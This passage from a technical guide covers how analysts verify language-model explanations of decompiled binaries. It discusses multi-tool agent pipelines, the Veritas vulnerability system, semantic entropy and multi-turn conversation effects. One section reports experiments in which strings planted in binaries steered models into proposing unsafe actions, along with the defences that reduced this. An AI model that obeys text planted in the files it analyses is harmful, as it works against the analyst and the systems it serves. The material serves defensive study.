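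The fourth step tests whether the surrounding program supports the claim. Analysts can check an algorithm's name against the constants in the code, because many standard algorithms use fixed tables that can be looked up. They can also check imports. A program that sends data over a network normally imports a function for this from a system library. A missing import doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because a program can look up library functions while it runs or carry its own copy of the library. Analysts can catch many exaggerated claims about vulnerabilities by checking whether a suspicious function's callers ever pass it the input that would make it dangerous.

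*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes four situations: something is present in the file, other code refers to it, the program can reach that code, or a run has executed it. Strings need the most caution because finding the word "keylogger" in a program establishes only that the file contains the word. The analyst needs reachable code that records keystrokes to claim that the program does this, and a trace of a run to claim that it has done so.

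An analyst can settle questions about computed values by running the code, either the whole program on an isolated virtual machine or a single function in an emulator with chosen inputs. This shows what an encrypted string decrypts to, whether a checksum matches real CRC-32 output, and which branch the program takes for a particular input.

### Looking for omissions

To check for omissions, the analyst lists every call, branch, comparison, constant and memory write in the function, then marks the ones that the explanation conveys. Most of the unmarked entries won't matter, so the analyst decides which could affect the task.

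It's better to make the list before reading the explanation, because the explanation may steer the analyst towards the parts of the code it covers. A script can do most of the listing. SentinelOne uses scripts that extract all strings, imports, cross-references and function signatures in one pass, because an agent that chooses its own queries "can and will miss things". If the agent never looks up which code refers to a particular encryption constant, for example, it won't find the decryption routine.

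To find checks the developer forgot, the analyst can identify what must be true for each call and memory write to be safe, then look for the instruction that ensures it. For example, when a program copies data into a fixed-size buffer, something must guarantee that the length fits.

Checking every function this way is too much work in a large program, but it is worth doing for the functions that a verdict depends on, particularly when the verdict is that the code is safe.

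### Both checks on the signed-length function

The illustrative explanation of the worked function made five claims, and the analyst can confirm three of them by reading the instructions. The RC4 claim fails at the fourth step, where the analyst finds no key or table. Running the function on 64 zero bytes confirms that it isn't RC4, because the loop turns every byte into 5A, whereas RC4 would produce a varying sequence.

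The claim that the length check makes an overflow impossible rests on one instruction, `jg`. An analyst can test the claim by setting the length to −1 in a debugger just before the comparison. The program then continues to `memcpy` instead of jumping to the rejection. This shows that the check doesn't make an overflow impossible, but not that an attacker can supply a negative length, which depends on the callers.

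The inventory finds the same problem from the other direction:

| In the code | In the explanation |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the length with 64 | Yes |
| Signed jump to the rejection | The rejection, but not that the jump is signed |
| Call to `memcpy`, which writes to a 64-byte buffer | The copy, but not the size of the buffer |
| Comparison of the loop counter with the length, and a jump out of the loop | No |
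| Write of each byte after XOR with 0x5A | No, RC4 instead |
| Call to `checker` | Yes |
| Return value of −1 | No |

The second and third rows matter most to a vulnerability researcher. The copy is safe only if the length is between 0 and 64, and no instruction enforces the lower limit.

### Where the checks fail

An analyst can misread assembly as easily as a model can. The signed jump `jg` and the unsigned `ja` differ by one letter, and someone who skims the function expecting a working length check will probably see one. It takes little time to look up the exact meaning of each comparison that a safety claim depends on.

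Comparing the output of two decompilers can reveal mistakes that only one of them makes. But both work from the same instructions and lack the same information, so they can also make the same mistake. For instance, both might show one buffer as two variables, because the instructions don't record where the buffer ends.

Developers' own tests miss many such mistakes. The team behind the decompiler *dewolf* (2022) recompiled its output and compared the result with the original program on varied inputs. This exposed several bugs in how the decompiler converted and recovered types, which the developers say they wouldn't have found otherwise. A wrong type could hide the flaw in the worked function. However, the test covered only very simple functions, which called no other functions and used no global variables or structures. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a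 literature review, reports a similar limit in the work that established this way of testing decompilers. That work's evaluation mostly used unoptimised programs for x86 processors and excluded arrays and structures.

A run gives evidence only about the paths it takes. The function in the worked example would behave as the explanation claims for lengths of 10, 64 and 65. Malware may also stay inactive if it detects a virtual machine, or wait for a particular date. The analyst can force a branch in a debugger, but this only shows what the code would do if the program reached that branch.

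Obfuscation can make it impossible to check an explanation by reading the disassembly. Some programs keep their main code encrypted until they run, so the disassembly contains little more than the decryption routine. The analyst then has to run the program and copy the decrypted code from memory before starting any of the other checks.

There is little evidence on how often analysts' own checks catch a model's errors. Hu and colleagues point out that analysts may write the prompts, validate the outputs and decide when to overrule the model, which makes their contribution hard to isolate. The experiment by Basque and colleagues can't show how much running the code helps, because the participants had no debugger and the programs contained no traditional obfuscation.

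### Four tools in sequence

SentinelOne's system for analysing macOS malware automates much of the claim check. The company found that a model often reasons sensibly from bad data. For example, one tool may garble a character in a string, and another may present compiler-added code as part of the malware. The system therefore uses four agents, each with a different tool: radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. The agents use Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 coordinates them and writes the report.

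The agents work in sequence. Each one receives a table of the findings so far, examines the binary with its own tool, marks every earlier finding AGREE or DISAGREE, and adds new ones. Each is instructed to act as a "highly skeptical peer" and must formally reject any claim that its tool contradicts and record the reason. In a second round, the agents review one another's claims in a different order, and the agent with IDA Pro gives the final verdict. Every capability in the finished report has an address and a piece of decompiled code attached.

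SentinelOne gives several examples of errors that the system caught:

- In a sample of the malware SysJoker, radare2 showed part of a server address as `/api/req_res`. Ghidra showed the correct text, `/api/req/res`. A defender searching network logs for the first version would have found nothing.
- An early finding treated ordinary text from the Go programming language's runtime as the address of a hidden command-and-control server.
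- Binary Ninja's output led an agent to report a "download" command that the program didn't have. The only command types were "exe" and "cmd".

The system can also repair omissions. In a sample of WizardUpdate, only the agent with Ghidra initially found text hidden with XOR. The others confirmed the finding when asked whether that agent was right or had hallucinated it. Their confirmation is strong evidence if each agent decoded the text with its own tool, but much weaker if some of them just found the claim convincing.

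That ambiguity is part of the design, because each agent sees what the previous ones concluded. SentinelOne describes the result as a cumulative chain of evidence instead of a set of independent votes. The agents also share a model, and agreement is weak evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes.

An automated check can fail unnoticed. SentinelOne's scripts at first printed "Analysis complete" even when IDA Pro couldn't open a file, and the agent produced nonsensical findings from the empty output file. SentinelOne changed the scripts to stop with an error. So an analyst who reads "no suspicious imports found" should confirm that the tool read the imports.

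SentinelOne doesn't report how many errors the system catches or how many correct claims it rejects. It began testing with a known SysJoker sample so that it could compare the results with published human analyses, but those analyses may have been in the models' training data. The examples show that different tools can expose one another's mistakes, but not how reliable the finished reports are.

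### From data flow to debugger

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a narrower task and much better measurements. The system looks for out-of-bounds vulnerabilities, in which a program reads or writes memory beyond the end of a buffer or other object. It works on stripped binaries and reports only vulnerabilities that pass a test in a running program.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a bug in matio, a library that reads MATLAB data files. The program calculates a count from numbers in the file, reserves eight bytes for each item and then writes that many items. If the count is 2^61, the program needs 2^61 × 8 = 2^64 bytes, one more than the largest number 64 bits can hold. The result wraps around to 0, so the program reserves no space and writes past the end of the buffer.

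Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found the right place in the source code. It noticed that the reservation and the loop both used the count, reasoned that they would "wrap identically", and wrongly concluded that there was no bug. It made this mistake because it left the factor of eight out of its reasoning. The factor was in the code it had examined, so better access to the code wouldn't have prevented the error.

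Veritas tries to prevent such losses in three stages. The first, which uses no language model, translates the binary into an intermediate representation, a low-level form that keeps memory operations explicit. It traces data from points where an attacker can supply input to operations that depend on a buffer's size, and keeps a route only if it can follow a value from start to finish. This stage produces a short list of functions, with notes on which value to watch in each.

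GPT-5.4 then reads these functions one at a time, recording values, sizes and conditions as it goes. It reads both the decompiled code and the intermediate representation at the two ends of the route, because the decompiled code often shows a memory access only as an unexplained offset. Elsewhere it reads only the decompiled code. If the route seems to allow an out-of-bounds access, the model writes a candidate claim.

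In the last stage, a group of agents tries to confirm each candidate. They create an input, run the program in a debugger and use Valgrind, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses. The location, the type of access and the cause all have to match the claim, because a crash alone could have happened for another reason.

Zheng and colleagues tested Veritas on 20 known vulnerabilities from ten open-source projects. They reproduced each one and traced by hand how the input reached the faulty operation, which took more than 40 person-days. Veritas found 18 of the 20, a recall of 90 percent, and the two it missed were both in matio.

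The researchers measured false positives in two parts. For seven program versions, containing nine of the vulnerabilities, Veritas ran the final stage on all 623 candidates and produced no false positives, meaning that every candidate it confirmed matched a known vulnerability. The candidates were hypotheses awaiting a test, with duplicates counted separately, so 623 is not the number of real flaws. For the other programs, the researchers sampled 334 of 3,344 candidates and found two false positives. At that rate there would be about 20 in the full set, although two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

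The table compares these results with those of other methods. The false positives are from the seven program versions for which Veritas tested every candidate.

| Method | What it examined | Vulnerabilities found (of 20) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | Stripped binary | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Code with binary analysis tools | Stripped binary | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Code | Source code | 7 | 186 |
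| Codex | Source code | 5 | 24 |
| RepoAudit, an auditing agent | Source code, relevant files only | 6 | 21 |
| AFL++, a fuzzer | Program rebuilt for fuzzing | 2 | 0 |

AFL++, which tests a program by running it, reported nothing false, but it reached only two of the flaws in eight hours on three processor cores. Veritas has the advantage of testing a specific claim, which identifies the part of the program the input must reach.

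The false positive counts for the other methods may be too high, because the researchers counted any finding that didn't match a vulnerability listed in the benchmark as false, even if the flaw was real. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Veritas's design, since the Claude agents used a different model and the general-purpose agents had a two-hour limit.

The first stage seems to matter a great deal. A common alternative is to give a model all the functions within a certain number of calls. With a limit of four calls, this included every function involved in the 20 vulnerabilities, but it selected an average of 409 functions and connected them correctly in only six cases. Veritas's routes averaged about five functions and were correct in all 20. Checking only the callers would miss some of these connections, because functions can affect one another through shared memory without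 either calling the other.

The tests used programs compiled without optimisation, which are easier to decompile than most released software. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark may favour flaws whose data flow can be recovered from a binary. If the translation of the binary loses the relevant operation, it is missing from the model's input. A different type of vulnerability would need new rules for tracing and confirmation. Veritas has found one flaw outside the benchmark, a previously unknown out-of-bounds read in an Apple library for 3D scenes, which received an official vulnerability number.

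Confirmation, the final stage, is the expensive part: it took an average of 276 seconds and cost $1.79 per candidate. At that rate, testing 623 candidates would take about 48 hours of machine time and cost about $1,100. That may be reasonable for an important program, but it is far more than most analysts would spend checking a summary.

### When tools repeat the same evidence

SentinelOne's approach works best when different tools disagree. If Ghidra and IDA Pro both show the text `/api/req/res`, they have probably extracted it correctly, but their agreement doesn't count as two pieces of evidence that the program contacts that address, because both are displaying the same bytes.

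Santos-Grueiro tested how this can produce false claims. He built 16 harmless programs and, in one version of each, made tools display signs of a capability that the program didn't have. He examined the programs with Ghidra, r2pipe (an interface to radare2) and the analysis framework angr. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote reports from the combined results, which gave 32 cases.

The first rule validated a claim if the report cited enough records of the right kind, counting each tool's record separately. It validated the false claim in all 32 cases. The second rule grouped records with a common origin before counting them. It validated none of the false claims, and still validated all 32 true claims in a separate set of tests. The reports and their citations were the same under both rules, so the difference came from the counting.

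In half the programs, the tools pointed to different places in the binary whose contents came from one earlier source. Grouping by location let all 16 of these false claims through, and the rule worked only when it could follow each item's recorded history. The experiment provided this history, but an analyst would have to work it out, for example by checking whether a string, a variable name and a tool's label all come from the same text.

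Using a single tool didn't solve the problem either. In a subset of eight programs, the first rule then validated none of the false claims, but almost none of those reports cited usable evidence. The rule validated 16 of 16 true claims with Ghidra, but only nine of 16 with r2pipe and five of 16 with angr. Combining tools recovers useful evidence, as long as the analyst keeps track of where it came from.

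A rejected claim can also remain elsewhere in a report. In all 32 cases, the report's free text repeated the false claim outside the field the rules controlled. Santos-Grueiro solved this by generating the final report only from the checked claims. An analyst who rejects a claim should look for it in the summary and the function names too.

The same work examines text planted in a binary to influence a model. The person who writes a program controls its strings and names, and the model receives them along with the analyst's instructions. In a test with 20 other programs and the same two models, planted text led the models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. They never did so with clean versions of the programs. Marking everything from the binary as data reduced the number of unsafe proposals to 15. A control outside the model then blocked all 15, while allowing all 40 matching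 requests from the analyst.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In the later experiment with real analysis tools, planted text reached the models in 32 sessions and never led to the unsafe proposal. An earlier exploratory study tested four models against a wider range of manipulations, including false evidence. Without protection, the models adopted the planted conclusion or instruction in 38 of 480 cases, about 8 percent. All the programs were small and artificial, so these figures don't measure how often real malware misleads a model. Still, they give analysts a reason to check any part of an explanation that repeats claims about the program that appear in its own text.

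## Asking again, starting a new conversation and asking another model

An analyst can repeat the question, challenge the answer, start a new conversation or ask a different model. These methods are quicker than checking the explanation against the binary, and they don't require reading assembly. They compare answers only with each other, so they help an analyst decide which claims to check first but can't confirm a claim.

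Nearly all the measurements come from tasks other than explaining binary code, such as factual questions, multiple-choice exams, school maths and short Python programs. The exception is Celebi, a system for analysing malware, but the abstract describing it gives no error rates. The reasons these methods work or fail probably apply to decompiled code, but the percentages may not.

### Repeating the same question

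Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. To repeat a question properly, the analyst enters the same code and wording in several separate conversations. Asking again in the same conversation is a different test, because the model also receives its first answer. Repetition is of little use if the software sets the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to zero, because the answers will be nearly identical whether or not they are right.

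Suppose an analyst asks which constant the loop in the worked example uses. The code contains 0x5A, so a model that reads it correctly will answer 0x5A every time. If the analyst instead asks what the developer called the function, the code doesn't contain the name, and the model may suggest `decode_msg` in one conversation, `check_token` in the next and `verify_packet` in a third. Answers that vary like this probably aren't based on the code.

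Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so "XORs each byte with 0x5A" and "combines every byte with 90 using exclusive or" count as the same answer. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, sets out the calculation. A language-comparison model checks whether two answers imply each other and, if they do, puts them in the same group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is:

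H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

For example, ten answers about the loop might include six that describe an XOR with a constant, three that describe RC4 and one that describes a checksum. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.90, using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and log 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Dividing 0.90 by that maximum gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

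An analyst can get much of the benefit by comparing three to five answers by eye, one claim at a time. Automated scoring takes a lot of computation because it needs many answers to each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced an entropy estimator that needs 41 percent fewer answers, on average, for the same performance.

Answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. One may say that the function "checks a message" and another that it "decodes a buffer". Or only one answer in five may mention that the length comparison is signed, even though that is the most important detail. Asking repeatedly is therefore an easy way to look for omissions, as long as the analyst collects every detail that any answer mentions and checks each one against the code.

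Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. But a decompiler's mistake, a familiar constant or a copy operation that looks dangerous could lead a model to the same wrong answer every time. If a model wrongly named RC4 in all ten of its answers, the entropy would be zero and the answers would look perfectly reliable by this measure. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly argues that, for explanations in general, a model can be statistically confident in one that is invalid.

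Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly for 20 percent of functions, and the analyst asks three times. If the errors are independent, all three answers are wrong for 0.8 percent of functions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that the model gets 10 percent of functions wrong every time and that its errors on the rest are independent. For the overall error rate to stay at 20 percent, the model must get one in nine answers wrong on the other functions, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three answers are wrong is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent.

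| | All errors independent | 10% of functions mislead every run |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| All three answers are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| All three answers are right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| The answer is wrong, if all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |

In the first case, three matching answers are much more reliable than one. In the second, they reduce the risk only from 20 to 13.8 percent. More repetitions won't help with the misleading functions, and the analyst can't tell from matching answers which case applies. The 10 percent share of misleading functions is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for binary code.

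Repetition may also miss errors that follow from earlier ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims in long factual answers from four small Qwen3 models. When one false claim directly followed another, its entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower than that of the claim that started the run. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common as the claims that started a run. Once a model has wrongly written that a function uses RC4, it may describe the nonexistent key with little variation. Asking about each claim separately, with only the code, is therefore better than having the model continue an existing explanation several times.

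### Challenging the answer or asking for evidence

When an analyst challenges an answer, the model receives the code, its own answer and the objection. A challenge works best if it points to something specific. For the worked function, the analyst could ask which instruction stops a negative length from reaching `memcpy`. No instruction does, so the model has to either state this or name an instruction that the analyst can look up.

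Asking "Are you sure?" reveals the user's doubt but adds no information about the code. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites an earlier experiment, FlipFlop (2023), in which such challenges lowered models' performance. The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be less affected. Still, any model's changed answer could be either a correction or mere agreement with the user's doubt. An unchanged answer isn't proof either, because a model can invent evidence for a false claim.

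An analyst can test how easily a model gives in by objecting to something the analyst has already verified. In the worked function, where the comparison is known to be signed, the analyst could write, "I think this comparison is unsigned." If the model agrees, its other concessions mean little. If it points to `jg` and explains why the comparison is signed, its later corrections are somewhat more believable. This test should take place in a separate conversation so that the false objection doesn't affect the real analysis.

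The first question can influence the answer as much as a later objection. Here are four ways to ask whether the worked function has a buffer overflow:

| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Leading towards a flaw | "Where is the buffer overflow in this function?" |
| Leading towards safety | "The length check prevents an overflow here, doesn't it?" |
| Neutral but specific | "Which values of the length reach `memcpy`, and do they all fit in the buffer?" |
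| Neutral and open | "What must be true for each memory access to be safe, and which instructions ensure it?" |

The third wording doesn't suggest an answer, but it shows the model where to look, so an analyst who hasn't yet noticed the length check would have to use the fourth. An analyst can also ask both leading questions in separate conversations. If the model finds an overflow in one and agrees that there can't be one in the other, the wording probably determined at least one of the answers.

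The analyst should ask for the address and the relevant instructions before the conclusion, because a model that has already called the function safe may cite only instructions that support this. It also helps to ask what would prove the claim wrong. If the claim is that the function uses RC4, the answer should include the absence of a key or table, which the analyst can then check.

The analyst can also ask what the code does with a particular input, such as a length of −1, because the question has a definite answer that can be tested. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each and asked for the result. The models were right 85 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. Their step-by-step reasoning still contained errors that looked like normal steps.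 Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, got one result wrong because it misjudged how Python's `split()` function divides text.

Giving the models a tool corrected 58 percent of their calculation errors. The programs were Python source code, which has meaningful names and no decompiler mistakes, so the models may do worse on binaries. An analyst who can run the function should run it and use the model's predictions only to decide which inputs to try.

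### Starting a new conversation

Chat software normally sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message. If the model guessed in its second reply that a function implemented RC4, that guess is still part of its input twenty messages later, as are any names it invented and any suggestions from the analyst, such as "could this be a backdoor?" A new conversation that contains only the code leaves all of this out. If a claim then disappears, it may have depended on the earlier conversation rather than the code. For an agent, a restart can also interrupt the path-dependent lock-in described earlier.

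Laban and Hayashi measured how much worse models perform when they receive information gradually. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The researchers gave the models this problem either all at once or in five short messages. Across 15 models and six types of task, including maths, writing code and querying databases, performance was 39 percent lower on average when the information arrived over several messages.

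The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those early answers. When the researchers put the same short pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so rewording the problem wasn't the main cause of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi also tested whether a reminder within the same conversation would fix the problem. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two models on four of the tasks:

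| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Over several messages, then all of it again in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All of it in the first message | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the last two rows, the model had every fact before its final answer. The remaining gap of 14 to 18 points suggests that the earlier part of the conversation still made that answer worse. An analyst who notices that a model has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new conversation than to correct the model. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking that text to a new conversation.

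The problem has persisted in newer models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse when the information arrived gradually. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

These researchers also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (50.9 percent) but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong (14.7 percent). Making the replacement text as long as the original replies gave almost the same average result in a smaller sample, so shortening the conversation doesn't explain the gain.

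Removing the replies raised the average score by 0.22 for calling software functions but lowered it by 0.13 for writing code. Earlier drafts of a program presumably contain work the model can reuse. An analyst's conversation may likewise contain a correct account of a data structure alongside a wrong guess about encryption. The experiment kept all the user's messages, so it only approximates starting a new conversation.

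In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain the original result differently. They argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user wants. If so, an analyst can prevent some errors by stating the task at the start and telling the model that more functions will follow. Starting a new conversation could still help, because the analyst can state the task more clearly in the new first message.

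Models don't always perform worse in long conversations. Laban and Hayashi found no drop when two models translated a document a few sentences at a time, probably because the models could translate each part separately. Explaining ten unrelated functions in one conversation may likewise do little harm, but working out how ten functions exchange data is closer to the tasks on which the models did badly.

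### What to carry into a new conversation

Starting a new conversation also removes useful information, including the callers the model has examined, the layout of data structures and any mistakes the analyst has corrected. The model may then repeat those mistakes or describe a claim as uncertain when the analyst has already settled it.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations between people and chatbots to test how much of the conversation history models need. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. Deleting the entire history made the answers substantially worse.

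They also give an example of what they call context pollution. A user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE. When its earlier reply was still in the conversation, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new version. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly.

Short summaries save space, but a summary of a wrong answer preserves the mistake. "The function decrypts messages with RC4" is one sentence long and still false. For binaries, it makes more sense to carry over only what the analyst has checked:

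- the task and the question
- the code of the function and any relevant callers
- facts confirmed in the binary, with their addresses
- open questions, labelled as open

In the worked example, one such fact is that the comparison before `memcpy` is signed. The analyst should leave out both the model's conclusion that the function is safe and their own suspicion that it isn't.

Starting a new chat doesn't remove an invented name that a plugin has saved in the decompiler's database, so the analyst has to restore the placeholder name before copying the code. Some chat products also keep information between conversations, and an analyst who wants a clean test needs to turn this off. Decompiler errors and misleading strings remain after a reset because they are part of the code text.

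### Asking a different model

A second model has different training, so it may identify an algorithm or library that the first one doesn't. To get a separate answer, the analyst should give it the code without the first model's explanation. Otherwise, the second model reviews the first one's claims instead of producing its own, and a review can miss errors, as GPT-5.4's did when it found no obvious hallucinations in Claude's Turbo Pascal files.

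Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

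Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these other similarities. Therefore, even when the two best models come from different companies, their answers are less independent than they seem. A weaker model's answers might be more independent, but the analyst would have more errors to sort through.

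*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement in a test outside computing. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

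An analyst with the binary can often tell which model is right by checking each answer against the instructions, even when most of the models are wrong and a vote can't identify the right one. If four models call a loop CRC-32 and a fifth calls it a custom checksum, the fifth answer is useful because it prompts the analyst to compare the loop's output with real CRC-32 values.

Results from multiple-choice exams don't transfer directly to explanations of code. Exam writers often choose plausible wrong answers, and a model can pick only from the listed options. A written explanation can be wrong in many more ways, so two models are less likely to invent the same detail by chance. But models can also make the same plausible mistake about code, such as identifying an unfamiliar checksum as CRC-32. And if two models both answer a yes-or-no question like "is this function vulnerable?" wrongly,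 they must give the same answer.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overestimated their accuracy, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. For the same reason, an analyst who has a strong model check a weaker model's explanation may get an overly favourable result.

Changing the input as well as the model gives a better test. If the first model explained the decompiled code, the second can explain the disassembly, which doesn't contain the decompiler's mistakes. Both models could still misread the same instruction. Where their explanations differ, the analyst can check the instructions involved.

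### Signals from inside the model

Repeating questions and comparing models both rely on finished answers. Celebi, a system from the security company CyCraft, looks for signs of possible errors while a model is writing. Lin, Chao and Chen presented it in *Pay Attention to the Clue* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat USA security conference. In the abstract, they describe Celebi as a way to stop wrong answers from spreading between functions that depend on one another.

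Celebi extracts clues from the decompiled code, such as well-known constants and calls to system functions, and uses them to plan the analysis. It then tries to check that the model's output is based on reliable clues. A summary of the talk, *Clue-Driven Reverse Engineering by LLM in Real-World Malware Analysis* (2025), describes two signals for this check. One is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. If many tokens have similar probabilities, the model is uncertain at that point. The other comes from attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next.

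If a model writes "AES" while its attention heads give most weight to a table of AES constants in the code, the name may well have a basis in the program. The name is more likely to be a guess if they give most weight to something unrelated.

CyCraft tested Celebi on malware that came from the hacking group APT41 and contained more than 800 stripped functions. According to the summary, Celebi did better than conventional methods using the same number of tokens, and it resisted text planted in the malware to mislead a model. Neither the abstract nor the summary states how many hallucinations Celebi detected or how often it rejected correct claims, so its reliability is unknown.

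Research on other tasks gives reasons for caution about both signals. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about the next token rose when it began a false claim but fell by half within one token. A detector based on token probabilities might therefore catch the first invention and miss those that follow from it. In experiments with Qwen3-14B, Li, Li and colleagues found that the amount of attention an earlier reply received didn't show whether removing that reply would improve the answer.

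A model can also attend to a real clue and draw the wrong conclusion, as when it finds TEA's constant in hash table code and identifies the code as TEA. The analyst would still have to read the surrounding instructions to find the mistake. Analysts who use commercial chat models usually can't try this method, because the companies don't provide access to the attention heads.

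## How AI explanations affect analysts' work

An analyst who reads a wrong explanation may notice the mistake, believe it, or lose time disproving it, and error rates don't measure how often each happens. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from Basque and colleagues' experiment with 48 analysts, which is also the source of the scoring scheme and error classes described earlier.

### The survey and the experiment

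Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 43 percent were students, and 41 percent had more than three years' experience in the field. Two thirds used models at least sometimes. Sixty-eight percent called models occasionally beneficial, 25 percent highly advantageous and 7 percent unhelpful. The most common use was summarising functions (64 percent), and 17 percent used models to look for vulnerabilities. Respondents liked the explanations and variable names but complained of generic answers and of misleading ones that wasted their time.

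Forty-eight of the respondents then took part in the experiment. Half described themselves as experts, with an average of six years' experience, and half as novices, with an average of two. Each participant analysed two programs, RPC and Secrets, and had a model available for only one of them, chosen at random. They could only read the code in IDA Pro, then explained each program in a write-up worth up to 8 points.

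A plugin let participants right-click on a function and ask for a summary, an identification, new names, a search for vulnerabilities or the documentation of a library call. It also had a chat box. For the right-click features, the plugin sent the model the decompiled text of one function, without its callers. Participants could choose between GPT-4o (the default), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, which are all now several generations old. They made 1,517 queries, including 625 for summaries and only 34 for vulnerabilities.

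The main measure is the understanding rate, which is the score divided by the time in minutes. A participant who scored 5 points in 70 minutes had a rate of about 0.07.

### What having a model changed

Chance decided which program came with a model, so a difference between the two conditions is good evidence of the model's effect. Novices' average rate rose from 0.04 without a model to 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98 percent before rounding. Experts' average rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. (Elsewhere, Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate without a model as 0.06, which looks like an average over both of their sessions.)

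With a language model, novices no longer differed significantly from experts. This doesn't prove that they had caught up, because a test on groups of 24 can miss a moderate difference. Doria and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, make this point about such tests in general. When they compared AI agents with humans, they used a test that shows equivalence only if the data rule out a gap of more than one point.

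A higher rate can also come from a shorter session. A novice who scores 3 points in 60 minutes has a rate of 0.05 points per minute, and one who scores the same 3 points in 40 minutes has a rate of 0.075. The second novice was more efficient but didn't understand more.

The results for individual functions may explain why experts gained so little overall. The time that experts spent viewing a function differed significantly with a model for six functions out of about 50:

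- Four implemented known algorithms, including Base64 decoding and the cipher TEA. Experts with a model got through these roughly two and a half times as fast. (Basque and colleagues give the gain variously as 2.4 times, 238 percent and 248 percent.)
- Two contained custom code. Experts with a model were at least 314 percent slower on these, and returned to one of them, a request handler, up to 14 more times on average.

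Basque and colleagues conclude that experts moved their effort from routine code to unfamiliar code. The model may instead have explained the custom functions badly, and the experts spent the extra time sorting out the confusion. Viewing times alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Invented vulnerabilities

Twenty of the 96 write-ups contained at least one misunderstanding. Ten came from sessions with a model and ten from sessions without, so having a model didn't make these mistakes more common, but it may have changed what kind they were. Three write-ups, all from participants with a model, described something that didn't exist. Each reported a buffer overflow in RPC that the model had suggested when asked to look for vulnerabilities.

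The three participants received the suggestion about three different functions, so one confusing piece of code can't be the cause. They spent at least 231 percent more time than average on those functions, which is more than three times as long.

Three cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if models had no effect on how often people make false reports, all three would come from work done with a model about one time in eight. But the evidence for a connection is stronger than that figure suggests, because the researchers could trace each false report to an answer from the model.

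EURECOM, the French institute where one of the researchers works, reports much greater harm in its summary of the experiment. It states that participants pursued false hypotheses from the model in about 20 percent of sessions. The paper doesn't support this, because its 20 percent figure covers every kind of misunderstanding, and half of the write-ups behind that figure came from people who had no model.

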